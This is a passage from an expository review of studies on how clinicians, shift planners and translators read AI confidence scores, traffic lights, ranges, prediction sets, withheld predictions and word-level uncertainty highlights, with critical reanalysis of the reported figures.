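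Some changes in the data make the ranking of predictions by confidence unreliable, and moving the threshold cannot fix that. Doku studied film recommendations with a confidence score based on how many ratings the system had already collected. The score worked when the main problem was too little data about new users or films. When tastes changed over time, old ratings were plentiful but misleading, and raising the threshold reduced accuracy as often as abstaining at random did. Scores based on disagreement among models or on how recent the data were did better but did not fully solve the problem. The medical equivalent would be a tool that is most confident about the kind of patient most common in its data, when the hospital has since changed how it treats those patients.

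A hospital doesn't need confirmed diagnoses to notice that its tool has started flagging more or fewer cases. To find out whether the unflagged predictions are still as accurate as before, it has to check some of them against confirmed diagnoses.

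## How professionals read confidence scores, colours and ranges

Once the threshold is set, the designer must choose how to display the tool's result, and every format leaves the doctor something to interpret. A score of 72% for pulmonary embolism could appear as that number, the words "clot likely", an amber light, a range from 55% to 85%, or a list of two possible diagnoses, clot and asthma.

### Percentages and words

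A percentage is precise, but using it takes a lot of background knowledge. To act on 72%, the doctor has to know which event the number refers to, whether it matches the frequency of clots among her own patients, and how high the probability must be before she would treat. If the 72% is wrong for her patients, nothing on the screen will show it.

A confidence score may also cover less of a tool's output than it seems to. Many chest X-ray tools combine a confidence score with a heatmap, a coloured overlay that marks the suspicious region. Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026) interviewed radiologists and AI experts about such tools for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*. One AI expert warned that a confidence score "doesn't guarantee the heatmap location is correct". A score of 95% for pneumonia refers only to the disease, so the heatmap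 could still mark the wrong region.

Readers have to guess what number a verbal label stands for. Vasudevanallur Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues (2023), in *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge*, mention "very likely" and "90% probability" as two ways to describe an outcome. The two are equivalent only if the reader takes "very likely" to mean about 90%. In the blood clot example, assuming the illustrative costs and a perfect reviewer, a doctor who reads "likely" as 60% should ask for a review, while a colleague who reads it as 85% should go straight to treatment.

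### High and low scores in a breast-cancer tool

In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) tested AI confidence percentages with 28 clinicians in the United States. About 60% were radiologists, 18% were oncologists and the rest did other work in breast cancer care. The clinicians classified ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant, in batches of ten.

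The clinicians worked through the first batch without the model. For the second, they saw the model's diagnosis, and for the third, they also saw its probability for each of the three answers. For the fourth, the display added the suspected location of the tumour, and for the fifth, it divided that location into areas of high and low confidence. All the clinicians followed this order. The model's overall accuracy was 81%.

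The researchers called a score high if the model's top probability was at least 90% and low otherwise. They compared each with the batch in which clinicians saw a diagnosis but no score. An asterisk marks the differences they report as statistically significant.

| Outcome | No score | Change with a low score | Change with a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (scale up to 5) | 3.03 | −0.16* | +0.10 |
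| Agreement (scale up to 5) | 3.22 | −0.19* | +0.11 |
| Correct decisions | 73.8% | −8.7 points | −1.5 points* |
| Time per image (unit not stated) | 0.26 | +0.13* | −0.01 |

In a study by Rezaeian and colleagues, low confidence scores reduced trust in the AI and agreement with it, and decisions made with them took about 50% longer. High scores raised trust slightly, but the rise could be due to chance, even though the paper's abstract describes it as substantial. The researchers also report a small drop in accuracy with high scores, which they attribute to over-reliance.

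However, the accuracy figures are inconsistent. The study reports a drop of 1.5 points as significant and one of 8.7 points as not significant, which is possible only if the second estimate is far less precise. Based on the published p-values, its margin of error would have to be about 32 times as wide, but the two margins for trust are almost equal. The margins for accuracy would also be almost equal if two entries in the table were swapped. Depending on which two, either high scores lowered accuracy by 8.7 points, or low scores did and high scores had no measurable effect. The study is therefore weak evidence that high scores mislead clinicians.

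The clinicians were right in about 72% of cases where the model's confidence score was 90% or more. If those scores were well calibrated, accepting every prediction would have made them right at least 90% of the time, so over-reliance would also be a strange explanation for their errors. Either the model was overconfident or the clinicians rejected many correct predictions. Rezaeian and colleagues do not report the model's accuracy at high scores, so readers cannot tell which happened.

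The findings on low scores are more believable, but the display may not have caused them. The model produced the scores, so it probably gave lower ones to harder images, and a clinician may take longer over a hard image whatever the score. The displays also appeared in a fixed order, so practice and fatigue may explain some of the differences between them. The same problem affects the only significant change in workload, a 0.39-point rise in stress when the tumour's location was shown.

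### Under-weighting: the opposite of automation bias

A much larger experiment separated the effect of the display from the difficulty of the case. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from past patients. Each radiologist worked under four conditions in random order: the image alone, the image with the AI's probabilities for possible diseases, the image with the patient's clinical history, and the image with both. Most of these diseases have no definitive test, so the researchers compared each reading with the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

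By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants. Showing them its probabilities did not improve their readings on average, although their own probability estimates moved towards its predictions. Showing them the clinical history did improve their readings. With the AI's probabilities, their readings improved when the AI was highly confident and got worse when it was uncertain. The AI also helped radiologists who were unsure of their own reading, but made the readings of confident radiologists worse.

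These results give little support to the idea that high scores are the main danger. They deserve more weight than the breast-cancer figures because the experiment had eight times as many participants and randomised when they saw the AI's probabilities.

Agarwal and colleagues trace the missing benefit to two errors. The first is giving the AI's prediction too little weight, which they call automation neglect. In simplified form:

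revised odds = own odds × (strength of the AI's evidence)^w

A weight w of 1 is correct. A weight below 1 is automation neglect, and a weight above 1 is what Agarwal and colleagues call automation bias. Their use of the term is narrower than usual because it leaves out problems that nobody looked for.

Suppose the emergency doctor puts the chance of a clot at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, before she looks at the screen. If the tool's evidence should multiply those odds by 6, the correct result is 6 to 4, or 60%. If she gives the tool half its proper weight (w = 0.5), she multiplies her odds by about 2.45 and reaches only 38%.

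People who under-weight advice hold on to wrong judgements for too long, unlike people with automation bias, who give up correct ones too easily. Under-weighting wastes part of the tool's value, but it can't make decisions worse by itself. The doctor's 38% lies between her original 20% and the correct 60%, so whatever her treatment threshold, she will do either what she would have done alone or what the correct probability calls for.

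Unlike the first error, the second can make assisted readings worse than unaided ones. Agarwal and colleagues call it signal dependence neglect, meaning that radiologists treat the AI's prediction and their own reading as independent evidence, although both come largely from the same X-ray. The emergency doctor would make this mistake if she saw the swollen calf herself and let it triple the odds, because the tool has already counted the swelling from the nurse's note. Her estimate would wrongly rise from 72% to 89%. The tool hasn't counted the wheeze, because nobody has typed it into the record. If a wheeze is four times as common in such patients without a clot as in those with one, it should lower her estimate from 72% to 39%.

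The model that best fitted the radiologists' readings contained both errors. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to a radiologist working alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who can see the AI's prediction. They also calculate that assisted reading would be the best choice for many more patients if radiologists combined the evidence correctly.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) offers another interpretation of this experiment. Although the radiologists had information that the scores were well calibrated, many overrode confident predictions with less accurate judgements of their own. The paper suggests that using probabilities takes mental effort and that people under time pressure fall back on rough rules. Replacing the number with something simpler might not help, though. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026)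 also finds that participants under-weighted the AI's advice in a separate experiment where that advice was qualitative.

### Traffic lights and colour bands

A traffic-light display means readers don't have to interpret a number, but its cut-offs determine which differences they can see. Vasudevanallur Subramanian and colleagues used green for scores of 76% and above and yellow for 51% to 75%. A doctor who saw only the colours could not tell 51% from 75%, and might read too much into the change from 75% to 76%.

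*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* (Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt, 2026) directly compared colours with numbers in a study of 104 lay people, recruited through social media and a university system for psychology students. Just over half were students. All played a customer-service worker for a company selling Wi-Fi adapters, and answered ten emails by choosing from eight prepared replies that an AI had ranked. They had been told that the AI's first choice was right 80% of the time.

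In two of the emails, the AI ranked the right reply second. One group saw a traffic light beside each reply and the other saw a decimal.

| Scores of the first reply (wrong) and second reply (right) | Lights | Right answers with lights | Right answers with decimals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.24 | Yellow and red | 84% | 96% |
| 0.57 and 0.43 | Yellow and yellow | 88% | 66% |

In the first of these emails, the red light may have discouraged people from choosing the right reply. In the other, two identical lights gave people a reason to compare the replies, while those who saw decimals may have thought the reply scored 0.57 was clearly the best. Across all ten emails, the two groups were almost equally accurate, with 91% correct answers for lights and 92% for decimals, and they reported similar workloads.

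Two emails are too few to separate the effect of the format from that of the wording. The groups also differed on an email where the AI was right, and Markus and colleagues could not explain why. Every participant saw some sign of uncertainty, so the experiment cannot show whether either format is better than showing no uncertainty.

### Ranges

Users have to look at a range's width to read it, but Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, found that experienced shift planners often looked at its height instead. Twelve of the study's 16 participants were ward managers or assistant managers who planned shifts, and the other four were nurses.

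The prototype predicted how much care patients would need and how many staff would be absent in each shift over the next 30 days. Participants used three versions. One showed the forecast as a line, another added a lighter band for the 95% range, and a third also compared last month's forecasts with what had happened. In the versions with a band, an information button opened a note saying that a wider band meant a less certain forecast. The researchers drew the bands by hand to suit the questions, so the study tests how people read ranges, not how good the forecasts were.

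Participants easily found the days on which they needed to act, with average F1 scores of 0.94 to 0.96 in all three versions. They did far worse when asked about uncertainty. When they looked for the days with the least uncertain forecast of care demand, the average score was 0.38 with the band and 0.28 with the band and the past forecasts. For the days with the most uncertain forecast of absences, the average was 0.31 with the band and 0.50 with the band and the past forecasts. Many picked the band's highest or lowest point, although its width shows the uncertainty. A forecast of 4 to 8 nurses is much less certain than a forecast of 9 to 10, even though it sits lower on the chart.

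The band also made participants less sure of their decisions. Their average confidence was 5.00 out of 7 with the line alone, 3.94 with the band, and 4.44 with both the band and past forecasts. Lower confidence would be an improvement if it were limited to the uncertain days, but most participants couldn't identify those days. Their confidence had no measurable relation to how well they answered.

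Even participants who understood the band did not always see its use. One asked, "What do I do with the uncertainty?" The answer depends on how bad it is to have too few nurses compared with too many. If being one nurse short is three times as bad as having one too many, a planner should aim for the staffing level that has a 75% chance of meeting demand. Suppose the central forecast is six nurses on each of two days, with a range of 5 to 7 on the first and 3 to 9 on the second. If forecast errors follow a bell curve, she should schedule six nurses on the first day and seven on the second. One participant similarly said that high uncertainty about absences would be a reason to plan a buffer.

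The participants wore eye-tracking glasses, but Rollwagen and colleagues report the viewing data only for a separate task, in which the tool suggested six changes to a shift plan, with or without a short reason for each. When the tool gave reasons, the median share of viewing time spent on the advice rose from 19% to 24%, and the median share spent on the plan fell from 71% to 64%. Participants accepted about 4.5 of the six suggestions either way. Rollwagen and colleagues suspect that the reasons replaced some of the checking. They did not score the suggestions as right or wrong, so the study cannot show whether less checking led to more mistakes.

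Ranges may appeal more to people who have not yet worked with them. In *Missing Pieces*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave 51 gig drivers in four American cities a tool that recommended working hours and estimated their earnings. The estimates were averages of past earnings, not machine-learning predictions. Thirty-three drivers completed all seven days.

One group of drivers saw average earnings for the week, and another saw average earnings for each day. A third group saw a weekly range, from a pessimistic figure at the 10th percentile of past earnings to an optimistic one at the 90th. The fourth group saw the same range with more cautious wording, which described what "a driver following this schedule" would earn on average instead of what "you" would earn. All four groups also saw hourly estimates.

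Before using the tool, drivers who saw the plain range trusted it more than those who saw the weekly average (4.18 versus 3.34 on a five-point scale). Chen and colleagues had expected ranges to reduce trust by making errors more visible. The difference was smaller and no longer significant during the week, and it had disappeared by the end.

Drivers shown daily averages or cautiously worded ranges reported the lowest trust in the tool, but their reliance on it was about 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.32 for drivers shown the weekly average. A driver counted as relying on the tool if they planned to use it at least as much the next day and then completed that day's survey. The measure therefore partly reflects who stayed in the study, and it doesn't show whether anyone earned more by following the tool.

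Two of the seven drivers interviewed misread the range in another way. They doubted that any driver could have earned as little as the pessimistic figure. The range described how much earnings had varied among drivers, but they compared it with their own experience. Three drivers also said they paid more attention to the optimistic figure than to the average.

### Sets of possible answers

A set such as "clot or asthma" shows the doctor which diagnoses the model could not rule out, but usually not which is more likely. Its stated confidence is also easy to misread. In one example, *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) explains a set containing diseases B and D at a 95% confidence level as a 95% probability that the patient has one of them. A doctor would probably read it the same way, but the 95% holds only on average across patients, and the probability for this patient could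 be lower.

A higher confidence level produces larger sets of possible answers, and whether these help users depends on what they know. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) examines this with two simulated users who identify plants and animals. The expert always recognises the right answer if it is in the set, and the guesser picks an answer from the set at random. Suppose every set has five answers and 95% of the sets include the right one. The expert would be right 95% of the time and the guesser 19%. With two answers per set and 80% of sets including the right one, the expert would drop to 80% and the guesser would rise to 40%. Most professionals presumably fall between these two, and closer to the guesser on cases outside their specialty.

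Simulations cannot show how a real doctor would choose from a set of possible diagnoses. She might check each one in turn, prefer the one she already suspected, or look for an answer outside the set. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way to use a set is not well defined, and that researchers don't clearly understand how sets affect decisions compared with other displays of uncertainty. A coverage guarantee is therefore not evidence that a hospital's doctors would decide better with sets than with percentages.

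### What professionals ask for

Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong interviewed 11 radiologists and 10 AI experts in Thailand. The radiologists had all used AI for chest X-rays for four years. They generally found the heatmap and the confidence level most useful, although one said she was mainly interested in the heatmap. Several AI experts suggested coloured warnings for uncertain predictions. Participants from both groups warned against crowded screens.

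The researchers asked for opinions and did not measure decisions, so these preferences do not show which display leads to better diagnoses. One radiologist said she trusted the tool more when it showed confidence levels, but in Agarwal's experiment, radiologists saw probabilities of this kind and did no better on average. Most interviewees also believed that clinicians more often trusted AI too little than too much. This is only their impression, though it fits the under-weighting in that experiment.

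The shift planners, by contrast, made more negative than positive comments about the uncertainty display. Of 44 comments, 23 were negative and five positive, and one participant asked for a simple line. The line alone was easier to use and left people more confident, but it omits the information a planner would need to decide where to add a buffer. Nine participants wanted the tool to explain its forecasts, and one of them wondered why it could predict absences so much better on some days than on others.

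Radiologists in the Thai interviews wanted information that a percentage doesn't give: how the tool calculated its scores, how often it missed a disease or raised a false alarm, and which findings it handled badly. One pointed out that a tool without the patient's history could mislead doctors about tuberculosis. This information could help radiologists judge when to rely on their own knowledge, but none of these studies tested whether it does.

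### When a displayed score can improve reliance

Designers often say that showing confidence leads to appropriate reliance. This only happens if the score is calibrated and the user knows something the model does not. In a hypothetical example, a doctor uses a tool that gives half its predictions a score of 95% and the other half 60%. She accepts the predictions at 95% and uses her own judgement for the rest.

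| Situation | Doctor alone | Always following the tool | Using the score to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated score, doctor right in 80% of both halves | 80% | 77.5% | 87.5% |
| Calibrated score, but doctor right in only 60% of the tool's uncertain cases | 70% | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| Predictions at "95%" right only 75% of the time, doctor right in 80% of both halves | 80% | 67.5% | 77.5% |

In the first situation, the score raises accuracy well above what the doctor or the tool could achieve alone. In the second, the cases that are hard for the tool are also hard for the doctor, as they tended to be for the doctors reading ovarian ultrasound images, so she does no better than if she followed the tool every time. In the third, the score overstates how likely the tool is to be right, and she would do better to ignore the tool.

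An experiment by Vasudevanallur Subramanian and colleagues gives some support to the second requirement, though only from lay participants. They asked 201 people recruited online to identify plants and animals using an AI's ranked suggestions. Half also saw a percentage and a coloured bar for each suggestion. This display raised average accuracy from 52% to 57%, still below the 59% participants would have reached by always taking the AI's first suggestion.

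Participants said they knew more about animals than plants. With the percentages and colours, they identified 63% of the animals and 53% of the plants, while the AI alone identified 62% and 58%. This fits the idea that users need knowledge of their own, but the difference for animals is too small to count as a real advantage over the AI.

Agarwal's study of radiologists suggests that the two requirements are not enough. The radiologists had information that the scores were well calibrated, and they benefited from the clinical history, which the AI did not have, yet on average they gained nothing from seeing its probabilities. A user also has to give the score its proper weight and know which evidence it already includes. The emergency doctor can be fairly sure that the 72% was calculated without the wheeze, but a radiologist looking at the same X-ray as the AI can seldom tell so clearly which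 of their own evidence is already in the score.

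## What professionals do when the tool withholds a prediction

A designer who doubts that doctors can correctly weigh a score of 72% may prefer to show no score when the model is unsure. With this approach, called selective prediction, the emergency doctor would see a notice that the tool had abstained and would decide about the scan herself.

To estimate the benefit of withholding predictions, researchers usually use records of past decisions that doctors made without a tool, as in the CoDoC simulations. This method assumes that doctors who know the tool has withheld a prediction decide as they would if there were no tool.

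A Dutch study that ran a simulation on past mammogram records made the same assumption. Applied Radiology's *Hybrid AI-Radiologist Mammography Strategy Cuts Workload by 38% Without Sacrificing Accuracy* reports that the AI decided the 38% of examinations on which it was certain, and radiologists' readings decided the rest. Together they found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations, compared with 6.7 for two radiologists. The lead researcher, Sarah Verboom, told Allegretto, in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, that radiologists also made more mistakes on the examinations the AI was uncertain about. The simulation accounts for those mistakes because they are already in the records, but it can't account for radiologists reading differently once they know they were sent a mammogram because the AI was uncertain.

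### A test with 259 clinicians

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested the assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states (*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, 2025, revised 2026). About three-quarters were physicians, and nearly all the others were physician assistants or nurse practitioners.

The clinicians read descriptions of 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure. Its three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease. A patient can have any combination of the three, or none, and each has its own treatment. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's records to determine the correct diagnoses.

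Each clinician treated nine patients, the first three without a tool. For the other six, a model gave each condition a score from 0 to 100, where 50 or more meant the condition was likely. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of some scores. Before continuing, they had to confirm that the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" when it defers.

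The model made 135 predictions, three for each patient. The researchers marked 28 for withholding, about nine in ten of which were wrong. The table shows how clinicians treated the conditions in those 28 predictions. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from working without the tool.

| Treatment decisions | No tool | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 62% | 50%* | 55% |
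| False negatives (condition present, not treated) | 31% | 41%* | 42%* |
| False positives (condition absent, treated) | 40% | 55%* | 41% |

Wrong predictions increased both unnecessary treatment and undertreatment. Withholding them removed the extra unnecessary treatment but none of the extra undertreatment, which may be the more harmful error in respiratory failure. For every 100 conditions that needed treatment, clinicians left about 11 more untreated after a deferral message than with no tool.

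The tool still helped overall. Both groups saw the other 107 predictions, 91% of which were correct. On these, treatment accuracy was 76% without the tool, 81% in the group that saw every score and 83% in the group with deferrals. Weighted by the size of the two sets, overall accuracy was about 73% without the tool, 75% with every prediction shown and 77% with some withheld. If clinicians had kept their unaided accuracy of 62% on the withheld predictions, as assumed in simulations, overall accuracy with withholding would have been nearly 79%.

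The finding about undertreatment is less secure than the table suggests. Jabbour and colleagues preregistered diagnostic accuracy as their primary outcome, and withholding the prediction almost restored it to the unaided level (63% without the tool, 53% with the prediction shown, 62% with it withheld). Missed diagnoses rose from 39% to 46% when the prediction was withheld, but the rise was not statistically significant. All participants began with the patients they treated without the tool, so practice or fatigue may account for part of any change from that baseline.

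### How clinicians may interpret a deferral

Jabbour and colleagues suggest two reasons why a deferral might lead to undertreatment. Clinicians may take a deferral to mean that the condition is absent, even after confirming that it doesn't mean this. Or they may give more weight to the conditions that still have scores, because those come to mind more easily. A doctor who sees a high score for pneumonia and a deferral for heart failure already has one explanation for the patient's breathlessness and may not look for another.

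The diagnoses fit the first explanation fairly well. After a deferral, clinicians missed more conditions but also diagnosed fewer conditions that patients did not have (21%, down from 28%), as one would expect if they leaned towards "no". The treatment decisions fit it less well, because undertreatment rose but unnecessary treatment did not fall, so besides being more reluctant to treat, clinicians were worse at telling which patients needed treatment.

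There is little sign that clinicians gave the remaining scores too much weight. Doing so might have led them to overtreat the conditions those scores covered, but their false-positive rate for those conditions was 16%, compared with 17% in the group that saw every score. This evidence is weak because most of the remaining scores were for patients for whom the tool withheld nothing.

When a tool uses a real threshold to withhold predictions, treating a withheld prediction as a sign of health could be a serious mistake. Suppose 100 of 1,000 emergency patients have a blood clot. The tool clears 800 patients, 8 of whom have a clot. It predicts a clot in another 40, 32 of whom have one. It withholds a prediction for the other 160, who include the remaining 60 patients with clots. A patient without a prediction therefore has a 37.5% chance of a clot, almost four times the average, so a withheld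 prediction should make the doctor more worried about the patient.

Jabbour and colleagues used the known diagnoses, rather than a confidence threshold, to choose which predictions to withhold. They withheld all the wrong ones and a few correct ones, to imitate an imperfect system. No hospital could do this with new patients, whose diagnoses aren't yet known. If a tool is calibrated and always predicts the more probable answer, it is right at least half the time even on its least certain cases, so no more than about half of the predictions it withholds should be wrong, compared with 90% in the study. A real tool would therefore withhold far more correct predictions, and it would still show the wrong ones it made with high confidence.

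The experiment is therefore evidence about how clinicians respond to a deferral message, and its estimate of the benefit of withholding a prediction is probably close to a best case. If deferral itself makes reviewers miss more, designers should also use that higher miss rate to calculate the review band.

### Differences by training and experience

Wrong predictions lowered the accuracy of physician assistants and nurse practitioners by 18 percentage points, and withholding those predictions recovered 13. Physicians' accuracy fell by 10 points, and withholding the predictions recovered 2. Undertreatment rose about equally in both groups when the tool withheld a prediction, by 11 points for physicians and 10 for the others.

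Earlier use of a decision-support tool seemed to matter more. Among the 78 clinicians who had used one in practice, undertreatment was 2 points higher after a deferral than without the tool, compared with 13 points higher among the other 181.

Jabbour and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory and did not test them for significance, because the groups were too small. Almost half of the gap between the 2-point and 13-point increases comes from the patients treated without the tool, whom the experienced clinicians undertreated more often than the others did (35% against 30%). After a deferral, the rates were 37% and 43%, each with a margin of error of more than ten points. The experienced clinicians were also older and more often male, and more of them were physicians. Profession can't explain the result, since physicians as a whole showed the full rise in undertreatment, but other differences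 might. A hospital therefore shouldn't count on the problem disappearing as its staff get used to the tool.

### Hiding the whole output

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2022) found that telling people that the model had deferred to them could improve their decisions. The 198 participants, lay people recruited online, judged whether photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. All 80 photographs met a real deferral rule, which applied when the model's score fell between two thresholds. The researchers chose them so that the model was right on exactly half.

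Participants saw each photograph with a notice that the model had deferred, the model's prediction, both or neither. The table shows how often participants were right. The bottom row is derived from the averages that Bondi and colleagues published.

| | No deferral notice | Deferral notice |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction hidden | 58.4% | 61.9% |
| Prediction shown | about 56% | about 59% |

Participants did best when they were told that the model had deferred but were not shown its prediction. Bondi and colleagues suspect that the notice made people expect a hard photograph and concentrate more, but they did not record how long participants took. The clinicians in Jabbour's study also rated cases as slightly harder after a deferral (1.27 on a four-point scale, against 1.17 without the tool), but their treatment decisions did not improve.

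Showing the prediction without a notice lowered participants' accuracy by 8.7 points when the prediction was wrong and raised it by only 5.1 points when it was right. People and the model tended to make mistakes on the same photographs. When the model was right, about 70% of answers already agreed with it, so there were fewer mistakes for the prediction to correct. When it was wrong, only 45% agreed, so there were more correct answers that the prediction could change to wrong ones.

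A difference between the tasks may explain the conflicting results. Each photograph involved a single question, so hiding the prediction left none on the screen. The clinicians considered three conditions and could still see scores for some of them when the tool withheld others.

The baselines also differ. Bondi's participants saw the photographs that had no messages partway through a task they knew involved AI, while Jabbour's clinicians treated patients unaided before hearing about the tool. Bondi's experiment therefore shows that announcing a deferral can be better than hiding a prediction without comment, but not that people who see the announcement decide as they would with no tool.

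Two experts who worked with the Serengeti photographs took the same survey, and the notice helped both. Even so, Bondi and colleagues do not expect the pattern to hold for every dataset, use or level of expertise.

### Deferral with guidance

A tool can also pass an uncertain case to a person along with the model's reasoning, which Strong and colleagues call guided deferral. Their language model gives the probability that a spinal scan shows a narrowing, with its best reasons for and against that finding. For one report, the reason for was a narrowed opening and a compressed nerve root, and the reason against was that the report did not name the condition at that point in the spine.

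In the pilot, 20 researchers with biomedical backgrounds, none of them spine specialists, judged the 30 cases on which the model was least certain. Participants who agreed with the model went straight to the next case. Those who disagreed saw its guidance and could change their answer.

All 20 became more accurate, and on average they outperformed the model alone. They could also tell the model's good advice from its bad to some extent, since how often they changed their answers depended on whether the model was right. By contrast, the doctor in the earlier example of 100 cases followed right and wrong advice equally often.

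The pilot can't show how much the written reasons contributed. Guidance appeared only after a disagreement, so participants who saw it could infer that the model had given the opposite answer. Knowing this might have been enough to prompt a useful second look, and the pilot had no comparison group that learned of the disagreement without seeing the reasons. Participants who made the same mistakes as the model got no guidance, so the guidance could not correct those mistakes. In a clinic, doctors might see the guidance before forming their own view, and a persuasive reason for a wrong answer could then do more harm.

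### Triage labels in breast screening

The PRAIM study covered 461,818 women in routine breast screening at 12 German sites (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). Two radiologists read each woman's mammograms, and each could choose for every examination whether to use software with AI support.

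The software had two thresholds. It tagged the least suspicious examinations, a little under 60%, as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. For the most suspicious 1.5%, a "safety net" alert appeared and marked the suspicious area if the radiologist judged the examination unsuspicious. The software gave neither a tag nor an alert for the remaining examinations, about 40%, which is a form of selective prediction.

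Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged normal, 30 seconds on those without a label and 99 seconds on those with a safety-net alert. They may have read the examinations tagged normal quickly partly because the images were easy, and the researchers could not measure reading times without AI. Some radiologists also read the examinations tagged normal in the AI software and the rest in another viewer. Eisemann and colleagues attribute this partly to convenience, since the other viewers had better zoom functions and made it easier to share annotations. These radiologists therefore had no safety net on the examinations most likely to show cancer.

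The AI also classified examinations that radiologists read without its software, so one can compare the two study groups to see whether the normal tag made radiologists miss cancers. The rates below are calculated from the published counts.

| Per 10,000 examinations classified as normal | At least one radiologist used the AI software | Neither used it |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to a consensus meeting | 519 | 509 |
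| Women recalled for more tests | 123 | 108 |
| Cancers found | 1.3 | 2.3 |

Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the tag could reduce unnecessary recalls by exploiting automation bias, but these counts show no such reduction. The lower number of cancers could mean the tag led radiologists to miss a cancer in about one in every 10,000 of these examinations. It could also be due to chance, since there were only 45 such cancers, or to how radiologists chose between viewers. Across all examinations, after adjustment for those choices, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, and recall rates were similar.

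Radiologists changed their assessment after 1,077 of the 2,233 safety-net alerts they saw, fewer than half, and these changes led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have been missed. That is probably too strong, because a second radiologist also read each examination and might have caught some of them. Only follow-up of the women whose alerts radiologists rejected can show how many of those rejections were under-reliance.

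Radiologists in ScreenTrustCAD, another screening trial, also seemed wary of warnings from AI. After a consensus discussion, they recalled 4.6% of women when only the AI had flagged the mammogram, compared with 14.2% when only one radiologist had (AuntMinnie, *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*). Yet *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2025) found that recalled women were more likely to have cancer if the AI had flagged them than if a radiologist had. This looks like under-reliance, but the figures don't show whether recalling more of the AI's cases would have found many more cancers, because a panel that recalls only the clearest cases will find cancer in a large share of them.

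Radiologists seem more likely to miss a cancer when they use an AI tool that fails to mark it. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a reader study of 60 mammograms, including 14 on which the AI missed something. On those 14, radiologists working without AI had 32% higher sensitivity (they detected more of the cancers) than those using it. *Automation bias in action* (2026), a conference abstract that appears to describe the same research, recommends taking this effect into account when setting thresholds. In this study, a missing mark meant that the AI had found nothing suspicious. If the software also abstained on some mammograms, radiologists would need a way to tell whether it had abstained or found nothing.

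Some programmes may stop showing low-risk examinations to radiologists. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the examinations tagged normal, recalls would have been 15% lower than without AI, and detection still almost 17% higher. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports on a 2026 study that put a similar design into practice, with radiologists reading only about a third of examinations. Detection rose by 15%, but recalls also rose by nearly 15%. The two programmes used different systems, which may explain why recalls rose in one when they were expected to fall in the other. But Eisemann and colleagues also assumed that radiologists would read the remaining mammograms as before. Radiologists who know that the AI has already removed the low-risk examinations may well recall more women.

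## Highlights that mark doubtful words: translators and programmers

When a screening tool's prediction for a mammogram is uncertain, the tool can leave the whole image to a radiologist. Withholding a machine translation or a block of code makes less sense, because all but three or four words may be right. Some tools therefore show the full output and colour the words that are likely to be wrong. These uncertainty highlights mark the model's own output, whereas the yellow highlights in the emergency doctor's record mark the nurse's note.

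### How a tool picks the words to mark

A translation model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before writing each one, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The simplest highlighter marks the tokens that had a low probability when the model chose them. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation*, compared this approach with others, expressing the probability as surprisal:

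surprisal = −log(probability of the token, given the text so far)

With natural logarithms, a token with a probability of 0.90 has a surprisal of 0.1, and one with a probability of 0.05 has a surprisal of 3.0.

A word can have a low probability without being a mistake. If "large", "big" and "sizeable" would all fit, the model may give each a probability of about 0.3. A tool that highlights every word below 0.5 will then highlight whichever one the model writes.

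Dropout, which reruns a network with random parts switched off, can help with this problem. The tool scores the same translation ten times and measures how much each token's surprisal varies. A word that gets a probability of about 0.3 in every run has low variance, so the tool leaves it unmarked. A word that gets 0.9 in one run and 0.05 in the next has high variance, which suggests that the model has not learned enough to choose.

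Designers can also use a separate detector trained on translations in which people have labelled the errors. One such detector, XCOMET, gives each token a probability of being a minor, major or critical error. By default it outputs only labels, so designers have no cut-off to adjust. Sarti and colleagues instead added the three probabilities to get one score per token.

For any of these scores, someone has to choose the cut-off above which the tool colours a word. On one set of English–Italian translations, 51% to 60% of the tokens that XCOMET marked by default were errors, but it found only 26% to 32% of all errors. Sarti and colleagues warn that translators might trust the unmarked words and overlook the errors among them. A lower cut-off would catch more errors but also colour more correct words.

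Choosing the cut-off with the best F1 score can produce a useless display. In the collection of translations that included the English–Italian set, translators changed about 34% of the tokens, and every change counted as an error. A tool that coloured every word would score about 0.50, while the best method, at its best cut-off, scored 0.55.

Translators also disagree about what needs changing. On social media posts and biomedical abstracts, using one translator's edits to predict another's gave an average F1 of 0.41, and the best detector scored 0.37. An earlier study that tested highlights of varying accuracy concluded that they need an F1 of at least 0.80 to help translators. If that F1 is measured against one translator's edits, even another translator would fall far short of it.

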